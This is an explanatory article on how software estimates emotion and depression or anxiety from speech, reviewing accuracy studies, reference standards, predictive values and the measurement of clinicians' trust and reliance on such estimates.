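# Calibration of human trust in AI estimates of emotion and mental health from speech

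## How software estimates emotion and anxiety from a voice

Software can use a recording of someone speaking to estimate how they feel or whether they may have a condition such as depression or an anxiety disorder. Researchers call the estimation of emotions from speech "speech emotion recognition". Companies that sell the technology for health care prefer the term "vocal biomarkers", meaning measurable features of speech that carry information about the speaker's health. The estimate for each recording may be a score, a category or a flag.

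In most uses, a person then reads the estimate, such as a clinician, a counsellor or, in research, a trained rater who listens to the recording and judges the speaker's state. Their trust in the software is well calibrated when it matches what the software can do. In practice, that should mean relying on estimates that are right and setting aside those that are wrong, which is hard because the reader seldom knows at the time whether an estimate is right. Part of the difficulty comes from what the software measures and what its number represents.

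### From the microphone to the screen

Suppose a patient talks into a phone for thirty seconds. The microphone converts changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, often 16,000 a second. Software cuts the stream into overlapping frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds, short enough that the voice stays roughly steady within each one. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so thirty seconds gives about 3,000 frames. In the traditional design, the software measures properties of the sound, some within a frame and some over longer stretches, and summarizes them as averages and spreads, so that the whole recording becomes one row of numbers. A statistical model turns that row into a score. Developers have fitted the model beforehand to recordings of people whose state they knew or believed they knew.

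Pause duration is the average length of the silences in the speech. Loudness is the intensity of the sound in decibels (dB). Moving the phone changes it, so developers often use its range within a recording instead of its level. Pitch follows the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, around 200 times a second in a typical woman's voice and nearer 120 in a man's. Jitter is the variation in pitch period from one cycle to the next. At 200 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so if neighbouring cycles differ by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1%. Shimmer is the same calculation for amplitude, the height of the sound wave. Listeners tend to hear a lot of jitter as hoarseness and a lot of shimmer as breathiness, but nobody can hear that a voice has 1% jitter. A rater can therefore check a claim about long pauses by replaying the recording, but mostly has to trust a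 claim about jitter.

Sonde Health, a Boston company, has published typical values for its own versions of these features in documentation for app developers. Sonde gives the features friendlier names; the technical names are in *Study Confirms Voices Ability to Detect Mental Health Issues*, from the trade magazine Speech Technology.

| Feature | Sonde's name for it | Middle half of speakers |
|---|---|---|
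| Pause duration | Pause duration | 0.25–0.60 seconds |
| Loudness (range) | Energy range | 5–10 dB |
| Pitch (range) | Liveliness | 0.15–0.30 octaves |
| Jitter | Smoothness (higher means less jitter) | 90–95% |
| Shimmer | Control (higher means less shimmer) | 80–90% |

These values depend on the tool as much as on human speech. For the previous version of its scores, Sonde gave the usual energy range as 15–30 dB, which does not overlap with the later figure.

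Sonde combines eight features into a "Mental Fitness Score" from 0 to 100. The app labels scores up to 69 "Pay attention", scores from 70 to 79 "Good", and scores of 80 or more "Excellent". In the previous version, "Good" began at 55. The middle half of users score between 72 and 81, so a shift of a few points can change an ordinary speaker's label. The company states that the scores do not predict depression or any other condition, and that airway infections, speech disorders and intoxication can shift them. It also advises against presenting scores as "normal" or "abnormal", but users may take "Pay attention" to mean much the same as "abnormal".

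### Measured features, learned features and audio language models

Models that use a short list of measured features produce results that are easier to explain to the reader, because someone can identify which feature raised the score. But these models can use only what a developer thought to measure.

Neural networks can instead learn their own features from audio. Some learn every step from the raw sound wave to the final score in a single training run. More often, developers start with a network such as wav2vec 2.0, which has already learned general patterns of speech from many recordings, and adapt it to the task using a much smaller set of labelled recordings. These networks convert a recording into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, whose individual entries may not correspond to anything a listener would recognise.

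The older approach, which uses measured features, is still the most common in clinical research. In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 evaluations of voice models against clinicians' assessments. Of these, 21 used only measured features, eight used only embeddings, six used both, and two trained models directly on the raw waveform. This is partly because samples are small, and a large network needs more voices than most clinics can supply. Researchers reported no method for explaining the model's output in 21 of the 37 evaluations.

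Audio language models are general-purpose systems that accept sound and text together and reply in text. A user can supply a recording, ask how anxious the speaker sounds on a scale from 1 to 5, and get a number and a paragraph of reasons, even if the model was never trained to use that scale. The model generates these reasons as text, so although they read like a colleague's, a mention of a trembling voice does not show that the model measured a tremor or that a tremor determined the number.

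The rater also needs to know whether the software works from sound alone, whichever design it uses. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) separates acoustic features, which describe how the voice sounds, from linguistic features, such as the variety of the vocabulary. If the software uses the speaker's words, its estimate partly repeats evidence the clinician already has from the conversation, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems. Product descriptions can be unclear about which features the software uses. HLTH's *Canary Speech, JubileeTV Partner to Embed AI Voice Biomarkers in At-Home Care* (2026) reports that Canary Speech's system analyses both acoustic and linguistic features, but also quotes the company's chief executive as saying that it analyses how people speak rather than what they say.

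### Expressed emotion, passing state and disorder

An estimate can aim at three different things, and product names rarely make clear which.

Some software estimates the emotion a voice expresses. An actor can sound terrified while feeling fine, and software that labels the performance "fear" is correct. For expressed emotion, the reference standard (the judgement or test used to decide whether an estimate is correct) is either the emotion the actor meant to portray or the label listeners agree on.

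A passing state is one the speaker actually experiences at the time, such as anxiety while giving a talk. Researchers may ask speakers how anxious they felt or ask trained raters how anxious the speakers seemed. The two answers can differ because many nervous speakers hide their anxiety well.

A disorder lasts for weeks or longer and involves much besides the voice, such as changes in sleep and appetite, loss of interest, and trouble at work. Someone with major depression can sound cheerful on a phone call. The strongest reference standard in common use is a structured diagnostic interview with a clinician, such as the SCID-5.

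Software uses the same features to estimate all three targets, which helps to explain the confusion. The American Psychiatric Association lists pause duration and speech rate as associated with depression, stress, dementia and cognitive impairment. Software cannot tell from a long pause alone whether a speaker is depressed, stressed or choosing words carefully. Developers also mix the targets in training. Some of the depression models that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed started from networks trained on CREMA-D and RAVDESS, two collections of actors performing emotions. That may be sensible engineering, but a model's success at recognising acted sadness is no evidence that it can recognise depression. Only one of the 37 evaluations was devoted to anxiety disorders.

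Many studies replace the interview with a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, with a maximum of 21 and again a common threshold of 10. Both are quick, and clinics use them widely to screen patients and follow them over time, but neither provides a diagnosis. For this reason, Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded all results that rested only on self-administered questionnaires, which removed several of the field's best-known datasets. The GAD-7 is also unsuitable for measuring a passing state such as stage fright, because it covers two weeks of symptoms.

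### Four statistics

When both the estimate and the reference standard are scores, researchers often report a rank correlation. They put the recordings in order by each score and ask how well the two orders match. With $n$ recordings, no ties, and $d$ as the difference between a recording's two ranks, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no consistent relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. The measure isn't affected by how high the ratings are overall, so software that rates every speaker 20 points too anxious still scores 1, although a clinic using a fixed threshold would flag far too many people.

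The basic measures for yes-or-no flags are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. A clinician looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is among the people tested.

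In an invented but plausible example, 100 of 1,000 primary-care patients have depression, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It flags 80 of the 100 patients with depression, misses 20, and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Of its 260 flags, 80 are correct, a positive predictive value of 31%. In a psychiatric clinic where half of 1,000 patients have depression, the same software would flag 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, a positive predictive value of 80%. A psychiatrist who gave flags the same weight in both clinics would be badly wrong in at least one of them. In the primary-care group, 720 of the 740 unflagged patients do not have depression, so flags and low-risk results deserve different weights even within a single clinic.

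### Who reads the estimates, and with which tools

In experiments, the people reading the software's estimates are usually research raters, who score recordings with and without its help. In health care, vendors have mainly targeted primary-care and telehealth staff, who have little time to screen for depression, and psychiatrists and therapists. Kleine, Kokje and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, showed 206 psychology students and trainee therapists two such tools. One analysed recordings of therapy sessions and gave the therapist feedback on interviewing technique. The other, modelled on Sonde's system, turned patients' voice samples into mood scores that a therapist might use to decide whom to treat first when places were limited. Participants' trust in either tool was unrelated to their intention to use it once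 the researchers accounted for other factors, such as perceived usefulness. Participants gave their intentions after seeing slides, and the study did not measure behaviour with patients, but the result is a reason not to infer trust from adoption.

Kintsugi, a Californian company, had offered the use that best fits the clinical picture. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides by its founder, Grace Chang, on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes software that analyses 20 seconds of speech during a telehealth call and gives the clinician a real-time cue to explore further. By mid-February 2026 the company had closed. Chang's *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* announced the end of commercial operations and the open release of its core work. The slides mention a submission under De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of lower-risk device, but *How to Get Your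 Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi never filed one. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026), by the journalist Robert Hart, likewise reports that the money ran out before the final submission. The FDA therefore neither cleared nor rejected the product. Hart also noted that employers or insurers could now run the released model without the safeguards of a clinic, though Chang thought underuse was the more realistic risk.

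Sonde Health's undated website, *Unlock the power of voice AI as a vital sign*, still advertises its platform with claims of early detection and lower staff turnover. PureTech, its founding investor, expects little from the company and, in an annual report of April 2026, classed it among holdings due modest capital, if any. Some of Sonde's customers are employers. In 2025 it announced a partnership to find blue-collar workers "in need of support before they are unwell", which puts the estimate in front of people who have no clinical training and have their own interest in the result.

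Ellipsis Health has moved from advising clinicians to talking with patients directly. In *Ellipsis Health* (2024), the nonprofit One Mind described a "co-pilot" that screened calls for anxiety and depression and sorted patients by severity. In April 2026 Ellipsis Health was promoting Sage, a voice agent that, the company says, analyses patients' vocal cues in real time and adapts its replies. As described, Sage acts on its estimate without a human reviewing it first.

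Canary Speech is the most visibly active of the four. Microsoft (2026) lists it among the partners whose apps run inside Dragon Copilot, an assistant that records consultations and drafts the notes, and says Canary's tools can provide signals associated with anxiety and depression. Canary Speech (2026) announced a version for Zoom telehealth visits in June, and in September the firm was publicising its place on a *TIME* list of health-technology companies. The listing shows that the firm is still operating, but it is not evidence that its scores are accurate. HLTH reports that the JubileeTV partnership also gives families "nondiagnostic" indicators of an older relative's mood and stress from about 40 seconds of a video call.

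Schools have used such software for more serious decisions. More than 80 schools around Cincinnati used an app from Clarigent Health to judge students' suicide risk from counselling sessions, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. The company appears to have shut down in early 2025. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association described the technology as "not yet ready for use in practice", although companies have been selling it.

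### Two clinicians

A patient might see a primary care doctor about back pain and mention having stopped seeing friends. The doctor plans to give the patient a PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, but drops the idea because the software shows a low-risk voice score and the appointment is running late. The patient is depressed, but the software missed it because the patient talks briskly to strangers.

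A therapist gets a warning about a long-standing client who has been joking all session. The therapist doesn't act on it because the client has a cold, and the therapist knows that colds affect these scores. However, the warning was correct because the client is relapsing.

The doctor's error looks like overtrust, which means giving an estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. The therapist's looks like undertrust, which means giving it less. One bad outcome is not enough to establish either, since low-risk scores in primary care are usually right and a cold is a good reason to doubt a voice score. The doctor did drop a question that their own evidence had already raised, and that counts against them. But to tell whether either clinician's trust is poorly calibrated, someone would have to observe them over many patients, with both right and wrong estimates.

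Engineers use "calibration" for a property of the software alone. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the recordings it marks as 80% likely to show depression, about 80% come from people who have it. A Mental Fitness Score of 80 is not a probability, so its calibration can't be checked until someone links scores to observed frequencies. Either model calibration or trust calibration can exist without the other. A clinician may ignore the percentages from a well-calibrated model. Another may work with software that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time, learn from experience to read "90" as "60", and so have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model.

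## How accurate the estimates are, and against what

Clinicians can match their trust to the software's accuracy only if someone has measured that accuracy, and the result depends on the reference standard. Suppose a drama student records a sentence for a collection of emotional speech. The director asks for a calm delivery, and the student gives one despite being privately nervous about the microphone. If the software's estimate is "anxious", it is wrong when compared with the emotion the director requested but right when compared with what the student felt.

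| Reference standard | What it gives for this recording | Is "anxious" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Director's instruction | Calm | No |
| Listeners' rating | Calm, according to eight listeners out of ten | No |
| Speaker's self-report | Nervous | Yes |
| Clinical interview | No anxiety disorder | No |

A developer who scores the software against the director's instructions would count this estimate as a mistake, and might then retrain the model until it ignored the signs of nervousness that a counsellor would want to know about.

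### Four standards

Researchers know what they told an actor to portray, but the actor may not convey it. The CREMA-D collection contains clips of 91 actors expressing five emotions or a neutral state. Cao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2014, reported that listeners who heard only the audio identified the intended state 41% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Software that agreed with a typical listener on every clip would therefore misidentify the intended state in most of them.

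Listeners' ratings measure how a speaker comes across. They are the right reference for software that coaches people for job interviews, but a weaker guide to how the speaker feels. Averaging many listeners' ratings cancels out their individual biases but not the ones they share, such as mistaking a naturally flat voice for a sad one. Some experiments on rating anxiety use a single expert's ratings as the reference, so estimates that reproduce that expert's biases are counted as correct.

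Self-report is the most direct measure of what a speaker feels, and questionnaires are cheap enough to collect from thousands of people, but speakers can hide or misjudge their feelings. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so a recording made on a good afternoon may be labelled with a score that reflects a bad fortnight. The match gets worse if the speaker fills in the questionnaire long before or after the recording. Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 studies in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* and found that 81% gave too little information to tell whether the interval between recording and assessment was appropriate.

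In a clinical interview, the clinician can ask follow-up questions and consider other explanations, but clinicians don't always agree on a diagnosis. Maran and colleagues cite field trials in which agreement on major depression was strikingly low even with the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Interviews also cost far more than questionnaires, which is probably why few researchers use them. Of the 105 studies, 51 used the PHQ-9 questionnaire or the PHQ-8, which omits the question about suicidal thoughts. Only four used the CIDI and three the MINI, both structured diagnostic interviews.

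### Results for depression and anxiety

Most of those 105 studies tried several algorithms or sets of features, so Maran and colleagues recorded the best and worst results from each. The best results averaged 81% accuracy and the worst 66%. A team that picks its model after seeing all the results will report accuracy near 81%, and a clinic that uses the model should expect less.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also a poor guide to usefulness. On average, 46% of the participants in these studies had depression, but in a population where 10% do, software that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate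 the two groups perfectly.

Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found a median AUC of 0.86 against clinicians' assessments, with a range of 0.66 to 1.00, among the 16 evaluations that reported one. The median sample across all 37 evaluations was 118 people, and a perfect score on a small sample is a reason to check for mistakes before buying the software. The only evaluation devoted to anxiety covered social anxiety disorder in Dutch adolescents, so it offers little guidance on anxious adults.

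Larger studies give steadier accuracy figures, though company employees took part in each of the three below. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested Kintsugi's software on volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own device. The company trained the model on 10,442 people and evaluated it on another 4,456. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%, measured against a self-reported PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

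Those percentages leave out 920 of the 4,456 people, for whom the software gave no result and recommended further evaluation. If high and low scorers were equally likely to get no result, the software flagged about 57% of all the high scorers and cleared about 58% of everyone else. Letting the software withhold a result is sensible, but the clinician then has to judge a fifth of patients without it. The model card for *dam*, the model Kintsugi later released, includes code that also allows for 20% of cases to get no result.

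*A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026) used speech from 30,135 people, which the researchers believe is the largest dataset of its kind. Most of them work for thymia, a London company. Participants read a text aloud and talked about their recent mood, and the model used both the sound and the words. On nearly 1,500 people whose recordings were not used in training, the AUC was 0.84 for depression and 0.83 for anxiety, again with questionnaires as the reference. The model's probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the observed rates by less than two percentage points on average.

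This is much better evidence on anxiety than the clinical studies offer. But some of the model's accuracy may come from people reporting the same thing twice, as when they say they have felt hopeless all week and then tick the matching box on a questionnaire, rather than from detecting anything a clinician would have missed.

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used ordinary phone calls between members of an American health plan and their case managers. During each call, the case manager asked the PHQ-9 questions. Annotators masked those passages with noise in the recordings and deleted them from the transcripts. Ellipsis Health ran its model, which uses both sound and words, on 671 calls without access to the PHQ-9 scores. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the threshold for depression.

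That result is encouraging for recordings that weren't made for software to analyze. The individual predictions were less accurate than the AUC suggests. They missed the true PHQ-8 total by 4.1 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 24 where most severity bands are five points wide, so a caller with moderate depression could easily get a score in the mild band.

### Emotion labels and language models

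Clinicians can't use these results to decide how far to trust software that names emotions, which Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded from their review. The CREMA-D figures also show that a single accuracy number for emotion means little by itself, because software could match listeners' labels well and actors' instructions badly, or the reverse.

With language models, it is worth checking whether the model received any sound. In August 2026, the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt ran a report headlined *Künstliche Intelligenz erkennt psychiatrische Symptome ähnlich gut wie junge klinisch Tätige* (2026), or "AI recognises psychiatric symptoms about as well as young clinicians". The underlying study, *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* by Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), tested ten models on text transcripts,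 as the report itself mentions.

The researchers filmed a trained performer simulating a patient in three interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. The reference was the consensus of three experts on whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. The 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the videos and matched the panel on 68% of the ratings. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both since superseded, matched it on 72%. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 65% of ratings, so a reference can depend a lot on who provides it.

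Nine of the symptoms, such as blunted affect and restlessness, can only be rated by observing the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these "not assessable" in 63% of cases, while the clinicians' most common answer was never "not assessable". The model's response was reasonable because it had only a transcript, but it means the study left out much of what a voice might add. The 72% figure does not show whether an audio language model would rate those symptoms better or give confident ratings based on meaningless sounds.

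Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled studies that used only spoken or written words and found an average accuracy of 80%, close to the best results from speech. In the 16 studies that reported balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), the average was 71%. A buyer might therefore ask how much accuracy a "vocal" product would lose if it had only the transcript.

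### From the test to the clinic

Researchers publish most models without testing them on a new population. In 25 of the 37 evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested the model only on other people from the dataset it was trained on. Only three evaluations tested a finished model on a separate group of patients recruited for the study, and only three took place in a working clinical or community setting.

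Many of the studies also use the same few datasets. A third of those in the review by Maran and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer. When dozens of teams test ideas on the same 189 conversations and publish the ones that work, some of those ideas will work only because of quirks in those conversations, so thirty-five studies of this kind are much weaker evidence than thirty-five studies of different people.

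A cruder mistake is to cut each recording into short segments and put some in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then get a test segment right by recognizing the speaker's voice from the training data, without learning anything about depression. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded 32 evaluations for this reason, almost as many as they kept.

A model can perform clearly worse when the language changes. Of the 37 evaluations, 23 used Chinese-language recordings, and the one evaluation that tested a model across both datasets and languages found a substantial drop in performance. The speech used to develop Kintsugi's released model is mostly American English, according to Kintsugi's *dam-dataset*. A clinic in Lagos or Glasgow would have to test such a model on its own patients before relying on the published figures.

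Accent and equipment made less difference in the large sample that Norbury and colleagues tested. For depression, the AUC was 0.84 for British accents and 0.85 for American and other accents. Results from phones and tablets were slightly better than those from laptops for depression and slightly worse for anxiety. Large and varied training data may have helped keep these differences small, but the comparison covers only accents and devices that many participants had.

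Equipment can also stop the software from producing any estimate. Mazur and colleagues excluded 31% of otherwise eligible participants (6,574 of 21,472) because their audio files were invalid. Researchers can drop those people from a study, but a clinic would have to ask them to record again or do without the estimate.

The effect of other illnesses is less clear. Maran and colleagues list fatigue, anxiety and medication among the factors that may distort results, and Mazur and colleagues did not collect information about participants' other conditions. Norbury and colleagues did ask about chronic illness, which made no difference to the AUC for depression and lowered the AUC for anxiety from 0.84 to 0.81. That is fairly reassuring about long-term conditions in general, but it doesn't help a therapist decide what to do when a client has a short-term illness such as a cold.

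Kintsugi's results differ most clearly between men and women. Sensitivity was 59% in men and 74% in women, while specificity was 84% in men and 69% in women. The software flags men less readily, so it misses a larger share of those with high scores, but at equal prevalence its flags on men are more often correct. A clinician who knew only the overall figures would trust a flag on a man too little and the absence of a flag on a man too much. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too few men, who made up only 27% of the training data.

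### What a flag is worth

With Kintsugi's figures, rounded to 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity, in place of the invented 80% figures in the earlier example of 1,000 primary-care patients, the software would flag 71 of the 100 patients with depression and 234 of the 900 without it. About 23 in every 100 flagged patients would have depression (71 of 305). In the company's own study, 69 in every 100 flags were correct. The share was higher there because over 45% of the volunteers had high questionnaire scores.

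The likelihood ratio gives the weight of a flag without tying it to one population. It measures how many times more often people with the condition get a flag than people without it, and it works on odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}.$$

Here the ratio is 0.71/0.26, or about 2.7. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A flag raises those odds to 2.7 to 9, which is the same 23%. Without a flag, the multiplier is 0.29/0.74, or about 0.39, which lowers a 10% chance to 4%.

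The doctor who dropped a depression questionnaire because of a low-risk voice score knew that the patient had stopped seeing friends. If the doctor would have put the chance of depression at 30% on that basis, a low-risk score from software this accurate lowers it to 14%. That is still higher than the 10% for an average patient, so a doctor who would give the questionnaire to an average patient had no reason to skip it. The calculation assumes that the software adds independent evidence, so a score based partly on the patient's words should lower the estimate even less.

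A flag this accurate is reason to ask the patient a few questions, but it is far from enough to justify a diagnosis or a prescription. Its usefulness depends on what the clinic would do without it. If staff have time to give the questionnaire to only 305 of the 1,000 patients, choosing the flagged ones reaches 71 people with depression, while choosing at random reaches about 30. If staff can give it to everyone, the software adds little and creates a risk that they will skip the people it did not flag.

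Even the figure of 23 in 100 is probably too high, because Kintsugi's study counted patients as having the condition if they had a high score on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 88%. If the software's result depends only on what a patient's questionnaire would show, its sensitivity and specificity for depression fall to about 66% and 68%, and only 19 of 100 flagged patients have depression. The true figures could be higher if voices carry signs of depression that the questionnaire misses. Veeva's trial listing, *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, describes a direct test in which participants would complete the questionnaires and have a structured interview with a psychiatrist, and the researchers would compare the software's output with the diagnosis.

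### Expressions and inner states

Some psychologists doubt that people or machines can infer a person's emotional state from their expression. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial movements. People often feel angry without scowling, and they often scowl when they are concentrating or confused. The link between emotion and expression also varies with culture and situation. So even software that detects scowls accurately is not detecting anger.

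The review was about faces, but voices raise the same problem, since a long pause can mean different things. The symptoms of a single disorder also vary widely. *Bridging AI innovation and healthcare* (Krautz, Langner and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 patients with major depression, so these patients probably don't all sound alike.

Defenders of screening can accept all this, because screening can be useful even if it produces some false alarms and depression has no characteristic sound. It needs only a statistical association strong enough that the flagged group contains more cases than a random group, as it does here, with 71 cases against 30.

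The reply works for deciding whom to question first, but the problems that Barrett and colleagues describe still cause errors. Because the signs are not specific to depression, about 77 of every 100 flags in the primary-care example are false. Because the link varies between groups, one that holds among American volunteers may be weaker among patients elsewhere, and somebody has to check. The reply also does not justify software that tells a manager an employee is "angry". The European Union cited similar doubts when it restricted emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

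A clinic can test an on-screen statement such as "People with this score have a 23% chance of a high PHQ-9 result" on its own patients within a few months. Wording such as "This patient sounds depressed" may instead lead the clinician to treat a weak statistical association as an observation about the person in the room.

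## Trust, agreement and reliance: what each means and how it is measured

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and people can have either without the other. A therapist may generally trust a voice-analysis product but disregard its score for a client who has a cold. A colleague may distrust the product but follow its flags anyway, because sixty voice messages arrived over the weekend and the colleague has no better way to decide whom to call first.

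Trust is usually defined as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. Clinicians normally face such uncertainty with voice software because they can check so little of what it measures. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully.

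Reliance means letting the estimate change or settle one's own judgement. Lee and See describe two ways it can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation in a way that violates its assumptions, as a clinic would if it used a model trained on American English to assess patients who don't speak it. Disuse is rejecting capabilities the automation has. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree, but for simplicity they describe people as either engaging the automation or not.

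### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a rater hears many long silences in an answer and decides that the speaker is anxious. The software has measured the same silences and also shows "anxious". They agree, but the rater would have made the same judgment without seeing the software's output. This will happen often with speech, because the rater and the software work from the same recording.

To find out whether the estimate influenced the rater, researchers need to know what the rater would have said without it, and they can't learn that once the rater has seen it. Most therefore use a two-step workflow, in which the rater records a judgement before seeing the estimate and may then revise it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took the idea from older research on how people use advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust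 to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice in various tasks, and 20 of them used more than one step.

The first judgement only approximates what the rater would have decided alone. Some people change their minds on a second hearing without any advice, so a careful experiment needs a comparison group that judges each recording twice and never sees an estimate. Asking for a judgement first may also change how people treat the estimate, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Alternatively, one group of raters can work with the software and another without it. This design measures the software's average effect, but it doesn't show on which recordings a particular rater deferred to the estimate.

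### A hundred recordings

A rater might judge each of 100 recordings as "anxious" or "not anxious", then see the software's estimate and have the option to switch. When the estimate matches the rater's judgement, the rater keeps that judgement.

| First judgement | Estimate | Recordings | What the rater does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps the judgement | 45 |
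| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps it on 6, switches on 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches on 20, keeps it on 5 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Keeps the judgement | 0 |

The rater alone would have been right on 60 recordings and the software alone on 70. Together they are right on 71. A rater who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 85.

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance only on the recordings where the first judgement and the estimate differ and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first resists wrong advice. For this rater,

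$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{20}{25} = 0.8, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{6}{15} = 0.4.$$

So the rater accepts most of the software's help but gives up a correct judgement more than half the time when the software contradicts it.

Final agreement with the software is 89%, counting the 60 recordings on which the rater and the software agreed from the start and the 29 switches. This figure doesn't show whether switching made the rater more accurate, though a product report might present it as a sign of acceptance. A rater who switched on all 25 of the recordings where switching helped, and on only four of the others, would also reach 89% agreement and would be right on 81 recordings. A rater who switched on only 14 of the 25 and on all 15 of the others would reach the same agreement but be right on 59, which is worse than working alone.

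Counting how often people end up with the software's wrong answers is better than counting agreement, but it can include mistakes the software did not cause. Raees and Papangelis found this approach, which they call the traditional view, in ten of their 22 experiments. For example, if the software is wrong on 30 of the 100 recordings and the rater finishes with the same wrong answer on 24 of them, "over-reliance" is 80%, even if the rater had already made the mistake on 15 of those 24 before seeing the software's answer.

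Schemmer and colleagues leave those 15 out because researchers cannot tell whether a person followed advice that repeats the person's own judgement. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but confirming a wrong judgement may still do harm. A counsellor who was unsure about a client and might have asked another question could stop when the software repeats the mistake. To detect this, researchers need to record the rater's confidence before and after the estimate, or what the rater does next.

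### Reading the two measures together

Either measure is easy to maximize alone, since a rater who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a rater who never switches scores the reverse. The two measures work much like sensitivity and specificity, with "switch" in place of "flag". If the rater in the example had switched in 29 of the 40 disagreements at random, the expected scores would have been 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1. The rater's actual scores add up to 1.2, so the rater can tell good estimates from bad ones slightly better than chance. Random switching would have left about 67 right answers instead of 71.

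An intervention can raise one measure and lower another, so reporting only one can make the intervention look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than people who got no explanation.

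Combining the two into one score can make people seem better at spotting the software's mistakes when they are not. If the software is right in most disagreements, people's scores rise when they simply follow it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people follow the advice more, but this effect did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

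Schemmer and colleagues also propose a criterion for appropriate reliance: the person and the software together must be more accurate than either alone. When the software is more accurate than the person, this requires the person to save more right answers by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. The rater here saves 0.4 × 15 = 6 and loses 0.2 × 25 = 5, so passes by one recording. That seems generous for someone who abandoned nine of 15 correct judgements, and the two separate scores are more informative.

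Their own experiment produced nearly the opposite pattern. The 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task unrelated to speech. Among those who got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. The software was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them, to get enough errors to study. Resisting advice that is wrong half the time may be reasonable, and the mix of right and wrong estimates will differ in a clinic, so these numbers can't predict how people would rely on AI there.

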